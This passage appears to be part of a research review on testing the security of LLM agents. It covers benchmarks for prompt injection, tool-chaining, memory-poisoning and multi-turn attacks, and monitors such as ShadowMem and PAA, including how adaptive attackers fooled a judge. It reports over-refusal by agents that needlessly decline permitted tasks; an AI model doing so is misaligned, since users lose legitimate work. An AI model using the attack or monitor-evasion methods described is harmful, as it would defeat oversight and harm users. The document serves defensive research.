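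The length of a run can be measured in turns, actions, minutes or changes the agent makes outside itself. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent had to get a web address from a colleague. The agent took 98 actions over 22 minutes but made only two outside changes, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person. Limits on actions, minutes and outside changes would each have stopped this run at a different point.

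Testers also have to decide how to count partial success. Li and colleagues had a model rate the attacker's progress from −3 to 3, and they counted only a 3 as a success. *ChemMat-AgentSafetyBench*, in which attackers try to get dangerous procedures out of chemistry and materials agents, uses four levels: the agent refuses or gives nothing relevant, names the dangerous target, gives some of the steps, or gives a complete procedure. Only the last level counts as a success, and the four models tested reached it in 442 of 1,728 runs (25.6%). This strict standard makes the success rate easy to interpret, but it treats a nearly complete procedure the same as a refusal, even though an expert might be able to work out the missing steps.

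Evaluators also have to choose how to count repeated attempts. Asif and colleagues ran each combination of scenario and attack up to ten times and counted the combinations in which the attack succeeded at least once. For GPT-4o, the share was 23% after one run, 42% after five and 51% after ten. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the safest model, it rose from 3% after one run to 11% after ten. The one-run figure estimates how often a single attempt works, while the ten-run figure estimates how many of the combinations a persistent attacker could exploit.

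Scoring mistakes also add up when one unsafe run in ten is enough to count a combination as vulnerable. If a scorer wrongly marked 1% of safe runs as unsafe, about 10% of safe combinations would look vulnerable after ten runs, which would account for nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's 11%.

### Proof that the attack caused the outcome

Agents make mistakes even when no one is attacking them. The office assistant might misread an invoice and pay the wrong account, and a tester who had planted text in another document could wrongly count this as a successful attack.

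Liu and colleagues guard against this by pairing each attacked run with an ordinary run of the same task. Both start from the same state, and the planted text is the only deliberate difference. Because an agent can behave differently on two identical runs, they require evidence in the record linking the planted text to the outcome, as well as a different result. A model made the initial judgement and people reviewed it. Of the 512 attacks reviewed, the reviewers dropped 33, or about 6%, because the evidence for the outcome or for its separate steps was inadequate.

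Repeating the task many times both with and without the planted text would give stronger evidence. If the assistant paid the wrong account in 30 of 100 runs with the text and 2 of 100 without it, the text would have caused about 28 of the 30 wrong payments. If the counts were 3 and 2, there would be little reason to think the text had an effect.

For a multi-step attack, testers also have to show that the steps worked together. *ChemMat-AgentSafetyBench* requires a later tool call to depend on the state left by an earlier one, which excludes calls that merely appear in the same record. The office assistant's calls form a chain if it saves a thief's account number and then uses it for the payment, but not if it looks up the weather and then pays the thief.

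The benchmark sets similar conditions for other attacks. Planted text in a tool result counts only if the agent read it. Memory poisoning requires the agent to save the text, read it again in a later task and use it. The leak from GPT-4o in *Injection-Execution Dissociation* would therefore not count as memory poisoning, because a bug had kept the malicious rule out of the memory.

A recorded dependence doesn't prove that the later step needed the earlier one. An agent that read a poisoned note might have done the same thing without it. Zhu and colleagues applied a stricter test by restoring one altered skill at a time and checking whether the harm disappeared.

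Under these rules, *ChemMat-AgentSafetyBench* gives little evidence that multi-step attacks are always stronger than a single direct request. Multi-step attacks produced a complete procedure in 24.6% of runs, compared with 28.9% for direct requests. Tool chaining (32.3%) and memory poisoning (35.4%) succeeded a little more often than direct requests, but the benchmark ran them only on agents with more tools, so the attack type may not explain the difference.

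### Checking the state or asking a model

A program can check whether an attack changed something it should not have, such as who can open a confidential file, or a language model can read the record and judge what happened. Asif and colleagues used both, but gave priority to the recorded state wherever it settled the question. An agent that writes "I shared the report" has not done anything unsafe if the sharing settings never changed, but a cautious reply doesn't excuse an agent that did change them.

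They also measured how well each kind of evidence recovered their final labels:

| Evidence used | Agreement with final labels | Unsafe completions missed | Needless refusals missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's last reply only | 71% | 22% | 18% |
| Model judges only | 86% | 11% | 9% |
| State and policy checks only | 89% | 7% | 14% |
| Checks and judges | 96% | 3% | 4% |

Programs were better at detecting harmful actions, and model judges were better at deciding whether a refusal was justified, which often depends on context. These percentages don't measure accuracy, because the final labels came from the same programs and judges, with people settling the doubtful cases. A mistake shared by the programs and judges would count as agreement.

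The checker also has to look at the state during a run, not only at the end. An agent could share a file with an outsider and then withdraw access, which would restore the original settings even though the outsider might have a copy. Asif and colleagues therefore record the state before and after every step. The rules can also change during a run, so the checker has to know what was permitted when the agent acted. In one of their attacks, the user relies on an approval that was valid earlier but has since expired.

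The test also found more failures when its environment kept the changes agents made. GPT-4o's unsafe rate was 15% in a text-only version and 22% in the full one, and the other 12 models' rates rose too. A test in which actions have no real effect will miss attacks that depend on what an earlier action changed.

When no program can check the result, testers rely on a model's judgement. In *ChemMat-AgentSafetyBench*, the harmful output is a written procedure, so a model judges whether it is complete and matches a type of hazard chosen in advance. Nobody checks whether the procedure would work in a laboratory.

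The choice of judge matters more when the same model helped make the attack. In STAC, GPT-4.1 planned the chains of tool calls, ran the attack and judged the result. Li and colleagues say this made the scoring more consistent because the judge understood the intended harm. Using the same model could also bias the judge towards scoring the plan as fulfilled. They limited this risk by running the chains in working environments. They list human reviewers and a judge from another model family as important next steps.

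### BLINDSPOT's five outcomes

An attack success rate lumps together everything that isn't a success. Asif and colleagues instead give each run one of five outcomes:

| Outcome | What happened | With the office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Safe completion | The agent finished a permitted task without doing anything prohibited | It pays the supplier's real account |
| Correct refusal | The agent declined or blocked a prohibited action | It declines to pay the new, unconfirmed account |
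| Unsafe completion | The agent did something prohibited or made it possible | It pays the thief |
| Over-refusal | The agent needlessly refused or restricted a permitted task | It declines to pay the real account |
| Indeterminate | A technical failure prevented a clear result | The payment system fails before anything is decided |

An agent can use exactly the same words to refuse an action the rules forbid and an action they allow. A test that counts refusals without checking the rules therefore can't distinguish a careful agent from one that also refuses allowed actions.

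The label "indeterminate" is for runs that broke, not for runs that the judges found difficult. Broken runs can be common. Wang and colleagues examined 58 failed runs of a system in which one agent coordinates several others. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding program then issued a final answer that no agent had written. These runs were not attacks, but a similar crash during an attack could be mistaken for a refusal.

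Calling a run indeterminate hides a bad decision if the office assistant orders the payment to the thief and only a later technical failure on the bank's server stops it. A tester who wants to assess the assistant's judgement should count attempted payments separately from completed ones.

BLINDSPOT has 35 scenarios in seven areas, such as finance, customer service and software operations. Asif and colleagues collected more than 2,500 trajectories, which averaged 14.7 turns. More than 500 of them fall under each outcome, although no model had indeterminate outcomes in more than 5% of its test runs. The collection therefore can't be a plain sample of those runs, and its mix of outcomes shows nothing about how often each one occurs. The rates for the 13 models are more useful:

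| Model | Attacks: unsafe completion | Attacks: correct refusal | Legitimate tasks: safe completion | Legitimate tasks: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2% | 78% | 94% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4% | 67% | 72% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 5% | 74% | 91% | 9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7% | 71% | 97% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8% | 69% | 88% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12% | 64% | 89% | 11% |
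| GPT-4.5 | 15% | 58% | 86% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 51% | 84% | 16% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29% | 44% | 82% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 38% | 31% | 78% | 23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 26% | 69% | 30% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 47% | 23% | 74% | 27% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 58% | 12% | 61% | 33% |

The rates of unsafe completions and correct refusals don't add up to 100%, presumably because an agent can also ignore a planted instruction and safely finish the user's task.

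The legitimate tasks matter because a low rate of unsafe completions doesn't show whether a model is still useful. Claude Opus 4.6 had the second-lowest rate of unsafe completions but also the third-lowest rate of finished legitimate tasks. Mistral Large 3 had the highest rate of unsafe completions and the lowest rate of finished legitimate tasks, so refusing many legitimate tasks doesn't indicate that a model will refuse unsafe ones.

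Asif and colleagues also built "safe twins", which copy an attack scenario but change the fact that makes it unsafe. For example, in an attack, the user asks the agent to send a confidential report to an outsider without approval. In the twin, the recipient is a colleague who is allowed to read it. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 74% of the twins, so it failed to finish about a quarter of the tasks even when they were permitted.

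*ChemMat-AgentSafetyBench* uses matched harmless tasks in the same way to test existing chemistry agents. A multi-agent version of ChemGraph produced a dangerous procedure in only 1.5% of attacks, but it also completed only 4.9% of the matched harmless tasks, so the low rate mostly shows that it seldom finished anything. Another agent, SKY, completed 71.2% of the harmless tasks and 45.4% of the dangerous ones. It refused 51 of 240 dangerous tasks on safety grounds but only one of 240 harmless ones, and this difference is much better evidence that it recognised some of the danger.

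### Errors in published scores

Hossain and Haldar, who measured how closely recorded links connect planted text to sensitive actions, combined two tests in which "true" had opposite meanings. In their own test, "true" meant that the agent had stayed secure. In AgentDojo's banking test, it meant that the attack had succeeded. At first they treated both the same way, which inverted every banking label. A refusal to pay counted as a successful attack, and a transfer to the attacker as a failed one.

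They corrected the labels before producing the published results, and checked them by hand. The corrected attack success rates were 74.1% for GPT-4o-mini, 0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the labels inverted, they would have been 25.9%, 100% and 99.3%, so attacks on the two safest models would have seemed to succeed almost every time. The percentages alone might not reveal such a mistake, but anyone who read a few of the runs would notice it.

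GPT-5.1's overall rate of 69.9% in the 20 February 2026 version of AgentLAB also looks like an error. Its five rates average 60.2%, and the other five agents' overall rates match their averages. Leaving out task injection, where GPT-5.1 did best, gives 69.85%, so a missing value is the likely cause. With an overall rate of 60.2%, GPT-5.1 would look less vulnerable than Llama 3.1 (66.5%) instead of more vulnerable. The paper's text also cites a figure of about 70% for GPT-5.1 as evidence that even the best models are highly vulnerable.

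Some of BLINDSPOT's figures can't be right either. Each run has only one outcome, but Llama 3.3 70B safely completed 97% of legitimate tasks and needlessly refused 10%, which makes 107%. Rounding can explain a total of 101%, as for GPT-5.6 Sol, but not this one. The problem matters because Asif and colleagues combine safety and usefulness into one score,

√(safe completion rate on legitimate tasks × (1 − unsafe completion rate on attacks))

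and Llama comes second on it, with 95.0 to GPT-5.6 Sol's 96.0.

Asif and colleagues also report inconsistent figures for agents that refuse at first and give in later. They report that this happened in 4% of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, but that only 2% of attacks on it ended unsafely. The figures for GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.6 conflict in the same way. The figures could all be correct only if they came from different sets of runs. The finding that GPT-5.6 Sol is far safer than Mistral Large 3 doesn't depend on these details, but small differences between the leading models might.

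Percentages can also mislead even when every count is correct. In *ChemMat-AgentSafetyBench*, the single-agent version of ChemGraph gave a complete dangerous procedure in 58 of 264 runs, or 22.0%. Another 119 runs were undetermined because they crashed, timed out or gave no final answer. Excluding them raises the success rate to 40.0%. When the researchers reworded the tasks to suit the agent's usual format, 85 runs succeeded and only seven were undetermined.

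| How the undetermined runs count | Original tasks | Reworded tasks |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 22.0% | 32.2% |
| Left out | 40.0% | 33.1% |

Whether rewording made the attack more or less successful therefore depends on the denominator. The paper compares 40.0% with 32.2%, which leaves out the undetermined runs for the original tasks but not for the reworded ones. A crash is a failure for an attacker who wants a procedure, so the first row better indicates how dangerous the agent is as it stands, while the second is more useful for judging how readily it complies when it works. ChemGraph crashed almost as often on the harmless versions of the original tasks (116 times), which suggests that the harmfulness of the tasks had little to do with the crashes.

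### Supplied steps and selected attacks

STAC supplies the early steps of each attack, so its average success rate of 91.2% would be lower for the whole attack if agents sometimes refused those steps. In a three-step chain, such as the one that destroys the patent application, the test supplies two steps. If an agent would take each of those two steps 95% of the time, the whole attack would succeed about 82% of the time. At 80% for each step, it would succeed about 58% of the time.

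This calculation assumes that a real history would leave the agent as willing to comply as the supplied one does. A real history might include the agent's own warnings or questions, which could make it more cautious at the end, but a live attacker could respond to those warnings. Only a test that starts from the first message can show which effect is larger.

Li and colleagues also discarded or revised any chain that didn't work in its environment, so their rates exclude attacks that nobody managed to build. In their test with real tools, 90.3% of the candidate chains passed this check, so the effect there was probably small. They don't report this figure for the main benchmark. They ran each condition only once, so small differences between agents could be due to chance.

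Selection matters far more for the 479 staged attacks by Liu and colleagues, because they kept only attacks that had worked. They tried combinations of task, goal and hiding place, and at least one attempt worked for 505 of the 837 combinations on Claude Code and 765 of the 1,016 on Codex. They then chose no more than one successful attack per task, preferring those that did the least damage to the user's work and had the most steps, and reviewed the chosen attacks by hand.

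Liu and colleagues warn against dividing 505 by 837 to report a 60% success rate for Claude Code. Some combinations of goal and hiding place got one attempt and others up to three, and their program skipped combinations that had already worked on the same task. Still, on each agent, every one of the 320 ordinary runs they started from led to at least one success.

### What zero successes can rule out

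When an attack never works in a test, the true success rate can still be above zero. Hossain and Haldar recorded no successes in 90 attacked runs of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on their longer tasks. If each run independently had a probability p of success, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − p)⁹⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/90) ≈ 3.3%

This is the one-sided 95% upper limit. If the true rate were higher, the chance of a result of zero would be less than 5%. The limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of runs. Hossain and Haldar used a two-sided interval, which puts the upper end at about 4.1%.

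Both limits treat the 90 runs as independent, but the runs combined 15 tasks with six attack goals. If the result depended entirely on the task, there would be only 15 independent observations, and the upper limit would be 18%. If it depended entirely on the attack goal, there would be six, and the limit would be 39%. The correct limit is probably between 3.3% and 39%. None of these limits applies to an attacker who studies the model and writes a new attack.

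### Risk over repeated exposures

An agent that reads strangers' emails all day faces more than one attack. If each exposure independently succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one success in n exposures is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an attacker has 100 independent chances, a 1% risk per exposure gives a 63% chance of at least one success. A 3.3% risk, the upper limit from the 90 runs, gives a 96% chance. Seeing no successes in those runs therefore can't rule out that such an attacker would very likely get through.

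Real exposures are rarely independent. In BLINDSPOT's tests, GPT-4o failed in 23% of the combinations of scenario and attack after one run, and in 51% at least once in ten runs. If every run had carried the same independent 23% risk, the ten-run figure would have been 93%. Some combinations were much easier to break than others, and repeating an attack where it can't work doesn't produce more failures. For example, if about half of the combinations never failed and the rest failed in 45% of runs, the rates after one and ten runs would be close to those that Asif and colleagues observed.

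A hundred copies of one false invoice don't give the fraudster a hundred separate chances, because an assistant that rejects the first copy will probably reject most of the others. In the extreme case, either all of them work or none do, so the chance of any loss stays at 1%. One copy in a hundred still succeeds on average, but the firm would face a small chance of losing a hundred payments instead of a large chance of losing one or two.

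Other kinds of dependence raise the danger as an attack goes on. Once the assistant has saved the false account number, each later payment to that supplier is at risk, even if the fraudster never writes again. An attacker who learns from failed attempts will also do better on later ones. However, the firm may notice the first theft and stop the rest.

If a firm doesn't know how the exposures depend on each other, it can say only that the chance of at least one success lies between the risk of a single exposure and the sum of all the risks. At 1% per exposure, that range is 1% to 10% for ten exposures and 1% to 100% for a hundred. The firm could get a more useful figure by simulating whole months of work, with the assistant keeping its notes from one invoice to the next, and counting the months in which a thief got paid.

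## Whether a multi-step attack can be stopped in time

The best time to decide whether to stop a payment is after the office assistant has filled in the payee, account and amount but before the payment tool runs. When the assistant opens an invoice with new bank details on Monday, the evidence of fraud is weak, because honest suppliers change banks too. By Friday, a reviewer who reads the whole record can see that the payment went to a stranger, but the money is gone.

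Liu and colleagues call such a pending step a boundary action. The term covers consequential actions and the delivery of a final result. A defence therefore has two main chances to stop the false invoice, when the assistant saves the bank details on Monday and when it sends the payment on Thursday.

### Warnings and text filters

The simplest defences add a warning to the prompt or filter the text that the agent reads. Jiang and colleagues tested two such defences against each of AgentLAB's attack types. When the user was the attacker, one defence added a safety reminder to the agent's instructions, and the other used a classifier, Llama Guard, to check the user's prompts. When the attack came from the environment, one defence repeated the user's request at each round, and the other used a text detector to look for malicious instructions in what the tools returned. The table shows the attack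 success rates, averaged over the six agents.

| Attack type | No defence | Reminder or repeated request | Classifier or detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent hijacking | 56% | 24% | 53% |
| Tool chaining | 91% | 72% | 54% |
| Objective drifting | 56% | 33% | 15% |
| Task injection | 54% | 47% | 12% |
| Memory poisoning | 51% | 32% | 38% |

The detector did best against task injection, where it cut the success rate on GPT-4o from 79.9% to 12.7%. On Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the reminder cut the success rate of intent hijacking from 27.2% to 6.9%, but that of tool chaining only from 73.3% to 57.9%. This fits the sequence view, since a reminder to be careful helps little when each request looks ordinary.

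Llama Guard's results fit that view less well. It stopped about four in ten of the tool-chaining attacks that would otherwise have worked, even though the requests in these attacks are supposed to look harmless. Some of the requests may have been less harmless than intended, like the "barbecue" instructions that were really about a bomb. Llama Guard may also have blocked many innocent requests. Jiang and colleagues give no task completion rates with the defences on, so we can't tell these explanations apart from their results.

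A text detector can greatly reduce the number of legitimate tasks an agent completes. When Wang and colleagues tested a similar detector with no attack under way, the share completed fell from 62.2% to 24.3% with GPT-4o-mini and from 86.5% to 24.3% with Qwen3.

In STAC, a malicious user asks for one harmless-looking tool call at a time. Li and colleagues tried to use prompts to make the agent think about the whole conversation. Their best prompt told it to identify everyone a tool call might affect and refuse if the harms outweighed the benefits. On GPT-4.1, this cut the attack success rate after one turn from 87.4% to 58.6%, but after three turns the rate was back up to 86.7%, compared with 93.4% without the prompt. The effect was weaker on three other models, where 71% to 78% of attacks succeeded on the first turn.

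The defence lost most of its value because the attacker could ask again after a refusal. With the prompt installed, GPT-4.1 refused 29.8% of the attacks on the first turn. If a refusal had ended the conversation, at most 70.2% of the attacks could have succeeded. But ending every conversation at the first refusal would also cut off honest users whom the agent had misunderstood, and an attacker could start a new conversation.

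ToolShield, which gives the agent safety guidelines drawn from earlier attacks, performed better, with success rates of 68.5% after one turn and 78.1% after three. The earlier attacks came from the same environments as the test, so the guidelines might help a firm less against a new kind of attack.

### ShadowMem's separate memory

A judge that reviews each action needs to know what came before, but a long record can bury an early warning. Wang and colleagues' defence, ShadowMem, keeps a short security record apart from the agent's own prompt. They took the idea from the shadow stack, a protected copy of the addresses to which a program should return after finishing a subroutine. At each turn, ShadowMem works as follows:

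1. The agent proposes an action, and the surrounding program holds it back.
2. A memory manager updates the security memory using the latest action, its result and any new message from the user.
3. A judge reads the updated memory and the proposed action, then approves or rejects the action and gives a reason.
4. If the judge approves, the tool runs. If not, the run stops and a human operator receives the reason.

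In symbols,

mₜ = M(mₜ₋₁, sₜ₋₁)

(dₜ, eₜ) = J(aₜ | mₜ)

Here m is the security memory, s the latest completed step, a the pending action, d the decision and e the reason. If a judge reread the whole run before every action, the total text it processed would grow with the square of the number of turns. With a short memory, the total grows only in proportion to the number of turns.

In one example, a user asks the agent to find a strategy document, look up an outside contact and email the document to that person. The memory manager first records that the document is confidential, then that the recipient is an executive at a possible competitor. The judge approves the search and the lookup but rejects the email.

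One small model, Qwen3-4B, plays both roles. Reinforcement learning rewards the judge for each correct decision. The memory manager's main reward also includes later decisions:

R(mₜ) = Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ · 1[dₖ is correct], summed over k from t to the end of the run

With γ = 0.25, a correct decision two turns later counts one sixteenth as much as one made now. Without credit for later decisions, the manager would earn little reward for keeping a detail that matters only at the end.

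ShadowMem cut the success rate of held-out STAC attacks against a GPT-5.1 agent from 100% to 8.3%, while the agent still completed 94.4% of legitimate tasks. These percentages are consistent with 2 successes in 24 attacks and 17 completions in 18 tasks. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 27% for attack success and from about 73% to nearly 100% for task completion.

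The separate memory may also matter less than the training. An untrained judge that read the whole record let 62.5% of the attacks through, and training it cut that to 16.7%. Adding the trained memory manager lowered the rate to 8.3%, which would be two fewer attacks if there were 24 in total. The memory manager helped more with legitimate tasks, raising completion from 77.8% to 94.4%. Without training, the version with a memory blocked all the attacks and all the legitimate tasks.

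Wang and colleagues also report that only 4.6% to 10.0% of attacks succeeded at each length, up to 24 turns. But a success rate that rounds to 4.6% requires at least 65 attacks, and they had kept only 41 out of the training set. The breakdown by length therefore probably includes attacks that ShadowMem was trained on.

ShadowMem raised the alarm an average of 0.06 turns before the agent proposed the harmful action, so it usually caught the action itself and gave little advance warning. That is early enough if the defence can hold the action back, but too late if it only sends an alert for someone to read later.

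ShadowMem did even better against attacks by outsiders. In AgentDojo's banking and Slack environments, the attack most like AgentLAB's task injection succeeded 92.9% to 98.2% of the time without a defence and never with ShadowMem. Completion of legitimate tasks fell by less than three percentage points on each of the three models. But ShadowMem had been trained on the same five kinds of attack, and the cases were split at random, so the same malicious goal could appear in both the training and test sets with a different user task.

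None of these tests covers memory poisoning, goal drifting or harm without a tool call, all of which Wang and colleagues exclude.

### Tracing what led to an action

Path-Aligned Attribution (PAA), an auditor that Liu and colleagues published in October 2026, uses an ordinary language model, with no special training, to identify where each part of a pending action came from. The model receives the starting instructions, the record so far and the complete pending action, but not the agent's private reasoning or anything that happens afterwards.

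PAA first lists every text in the record. It treats the user's task and the original system instructions as safe, and everything else as text that an attacker could have written. It then extracts the user's request and breaks the pending action into parts, such as the type of action, the recipient, the amount or a claim in a report. For each part, it looks for the text that supplied the value and the text that led the agent to choose it.

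A part can justify a block only if three conditions hold: the user's task doesn't warrant how the agent used the source, the effect is material, and the source either steers the agent without the authority to do so or conflicts with other evidence in the record. An ordinary program checks that the quoted passages exist, and the model judges what they mean.

In the refund attack described earlier, a message falsely claims that a refund never arrived. Copying the amount from that message is an ordinary use of data, but treating the message as a reason to pay again is steering. PAA blocks the payment because this steering conflicts with a record of the original refund.

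The distinction matters because agents constantly use text that outsiders could have written. If the auditor blocked every action partly derived from such text, it would stop 84% to 100% of legitimate actions. ROPE and CaMeL avoid this by restricting which sources may supply particular values or by fixing the plan in advance, whereas PAA relies on a model to judge how the agent used each source.

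The false invoice would be a harder case. PAA could find a conflict if the record shows the supplier's old account number, but if only the new number appears, the fraud looks like ordinary data. Liu and colleagues concede that PAA misses steering disguised as data when no visible evidence contradicts it.

They tested PAA on 3,112 decisions from their 479 staged attacks and the matching ordinary runs. The correct decision was to block the action in 1,140 cases and allow it in the other 1,972. They compared PAA with ARGUS, which allows an action only if the user's task or a trusted source supports it and the action stays within limits drawn from the task, such as permitted recipients. In the table, a false block means stopping an action that doesn't advance the attack.

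| Agent | Model used by the auditor | PAA: harmful actions blocked | PAA: false blocks | ARGUS: harmful actions blocked | ARGUS: false blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.1% | 6.0% | 44.1% | 32.5% |
| Codex | Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.0% | 7.7% | 47.3% | 15.8% |
| Claude Code | GPT-5.5 | 88.9% | 21.9% | 52.6% | 43.3% |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 67.9% | 14.0% | 55.0% | 30.6% |

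The comparison is somewhat unfair to ARGUS because it counts all 958 of the agents' final messages as allowed, although ARGUS gives no verdict on final messages. On tool calls alone, ARGUS with Sonnet 5 caught 75.4% of the harmful actions on Claude Code and 77.8% on Codex, much closer to PAA's 86.9% and 87.5%. PAA had a clearer advantage in its false-block rate, which was about 7% on both agents, compared with 48.1% and 20.0% for ARGUS. With GPT-5.5 on Codex, ARGUS caught more harmful tool calls than PAA (90.4% compared with 77.3%) but also blocked many more harmless ones (38.7% compared with 14.5%).

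PAA did worst on code review, where it caught 33% to 78% of the harmful actions, depending on the agent and model. In a typical miss, an attack had already corrupted a report, and PAA failed to connect the agent's final message to it.

Some of the false blocks are debatable. In one set of Codex tasks, the user forbade the agent to create files, but the instructions for its skills required it to write one. PAA with Sonnet 5 blocked 31 of the 91 legitimate actions in these tasks, citing the user's ban. The benchmark counts these blocks as errors because they are unrelated to the attack. Without those 91 actions, the false-block rate on Codex falls from 7.7% to 5.6%.

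Liu and colleagues replayed PAA's decisions in sequence to see when it would have intervened. With Sonnet 5, the first action PAA blocked was harmful in 87.5% of the attacked runs on Claude Code and 88.7% on Codex, and that block usually came at the earliest opportunity. Because the runs were recorded, the results show where PAA could have intervened but not what the agent would have done after a block. A live agent might try another route to the same goal or give up the user's task.

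### The cost of false blocks

A 6% false-block rate sounds low, but an agent may need permission many times in one job. If each decision is independent, the chance of at least one wrong stop in ten legitimate actions is

1 − 0.94¹⁰ ≈ 46%

At 7.7%, it is about 55%. Real mistakes may cluster in certain tasks, which would affect fewer jobs but affect some of them repeatedly.

The ordinary runs in Liu and colleagues' test were shorter, with about three such actions each. PAA with Sonnet 5 wrongly stopped an action in 5% to 7% of the runs that took any outside or lasting action. It also withheld the finished result in 8% to 14% of all ordinary runs. With GPT-5.5, the rate of wrongly stopped actions rose to 11% to 16%, and the rate of withheld results rose to 21% to 38%.

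The number of false alarms per harmful action stopped also depends on how rare attacks are. More than a third of the actions in the benchmark were harmful. If only one in a thousand were, and PAA kept its 86% detection rate and 6% false-block rate, it would block about 70 legitimate actions for every harmful one it stopped. An employee who has to review all of these may start approving them without looking, and could then approve a real theft.

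The harm from a false block depends on what happens after it. Holding a large payment until someone phones the supplier may cause a delay of a few minutes, which is worth accepting to avoid losing the money. Stopping the whole run because of a doubtful sentence in a report could waste an hour of work. A firm could therefore accept more false blocks on payments than on messages, but the benchmark gives each type of action equal weight.

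### ChainWatch and AgentDoG2

Two other recent proposals also look for danger across a sequence of actions. *ChainWatch* (Narayan, Jyoti and Singh, July 2026) adapts the kill-chain idea to tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. ChainWatch would sit between the agent and its tools and turn each tool call into 20 numbers that describe, for example, whether the call reads or sends data and how sensitive its inputs are.

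A hidden Markov model would then assign each call to one of six stages: reconnaissance, trust building, injection, escalation, lateral movement or exfiltration. Such a model infers the stage, which can't be observed directly, from the features of the call and how likely each stage is to follow the one before. Five rules would check the last ten calls for suspicious patterns. Two would block the pending call, for instance when the agent reads sensitive data and then tries to send it out. The other three would only warn a person.

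*AgentDoG2* (November 2026) introduces a family of small models trained on examples to judge agents' behaviour. Most of them read a finished run, which can help a firm investigate an attack or clean up afterwards but can't prevent the harm. The exception is AgentDoG-Step, which reads the history and the proposed action before the agent carries it out. Its training examples include runs that start the same way but then diverge, with the agent taking a risky action, refusing it or finding a safe way to finish the task. This is meant to teach the model to block the risky action without blocking everything that follows a suspicious text.

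| | ChainWatch | AgentDoG-Step, four-billion-parameter version |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Assigns calls to attack stages and applies five rules | A trained model judges the proposed action in light of the history |
| Test | Five attack scenarios from published research, traced on paper | 7,655 recorded steps from three benchmarks |
| Result | No measured detection or false-block rate | At least 87.9% of both safe and unsafe steps judged correctly on every benchmark |

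ChainWatch is still only a design. Narayan and colleagues chose illustrative values for the features in each scenario and have yet to estimate the model's probabilities from data. In one scenario, an attack redirects a victim's WhatsApp messages, and the only rule that fires gives a warning. The call would therefore go ahead unless a person stepped in, although the paper says the system would raise its highest alert.

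False blocks would be hard to avoid. In another scenario, the attacker checks a balance, lists the payees, adds a new one and transfers money, which are the same steps a customer would take to pay a new plumber. ChainWatch would also miss the link between Monday's note and Thursday's payment if they fell in different sessions, because it applies its rules to one session at a time.

The evidence for AgentDoG-Step is much better. Its main score is the lower of two rates: the share of safe steps a model allows and the share of unsafe steps it blocks. A model therefore can't score well by blocking everything. The four-billion-parameter version averaged 94.0% over the three benchmarks, slightly ahead of Gemini 3.8 Flash at 93.3%. On the hardest benchmark it scored 87.9%, so its false-block rate there could be as high as 12.1%.

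A guard model's scores may not carry over to new attacks. AgentDoG 1.5, an earlier model from the same project, judged about 80% of runs correctly in *AgentDoG2*'s tests, but it did little better than chance at picking out harmful actions in Liu and colleagues' benchmark. This was partly because the older model judges whole runs and some of the records did not fit into its input. AgentDoG-Step should suit the task better, and running it on the same 3,112 decisions would allow a direct comparison with PAA.

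### Which tests let the attacker study the defence

Attackers can adapt to an agent without adapting to the defence around it. The attacks in ManipulationArena, *AgentDoG2*'s benchmark, adjust to the agent's progress during a task. They succeeded 46.8% of the time against Claude Code with Opus 5.5 and 54.2% against Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol. Both rates are for agents without the new guard, and come from attack plans that had already worked in earlier runs.

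Most of the results above give little evidence about an attacker who has studied the defence. Jiang and colleagues' attacker reacts to the agent's responses, but they don't describe adapting it to the text detector. AgentDoG-Step's scores come from steps recorded in advance. Narayan and colleagues assume that the attacker can't find out ChainWatch's thresholds. Liu and colleagues fix each attack before the run and leave attacks on the auditor out of their threat model, although PAA reads attacker-written text that could mislead it. Li and colleagues did give STAC's attacker the exact defence prompt, but the attacker used it badly and did worse.

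ShadowMem faced the most demanding test, in which Wang and colleagues gave the attacker its design, prompts and decision criteria. When a malicious user targeted both the memory manager and the judge, the success rate rose only from 8.3% to 12.5%, which would mean three successful attacks instead of two if there were 24 attempts.

They then let the attacker read the judge's reasons after each rejection. A stronger attacker, Codex running GPT-5.5, succeeded 16.7% of the time, and 25.0% when it could also read the security memory. In one successful attack, the user wanted the agent to delete a confidential document and falsely said approved copies existed elsewhere. Nothing in the run contradicted this, so the memory manager recorded it and the judge approved the deletion.

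When an outside attacker worked through tool results, the success rate stayed at zero, even when the attacker could read everything ShadowMem wrote. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the security memory, which keeps the user's real request, so an instruction to do something else stands out however the attacker words it. A malicious user can corrupt the request itself, which leaves the judge with no uncorrupted version to compare it with.

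The attacker in these tests had the same number of attempts as before, and ShadowMem stayed fixed. As with adversarial training of the agent's model, good results against one attacker don't rule out that a stronger one would succeed. Better judgement also wouldn't have settled whether the approved copies existed, because the judge would have had to look outside the run, in the place where the user said they were.
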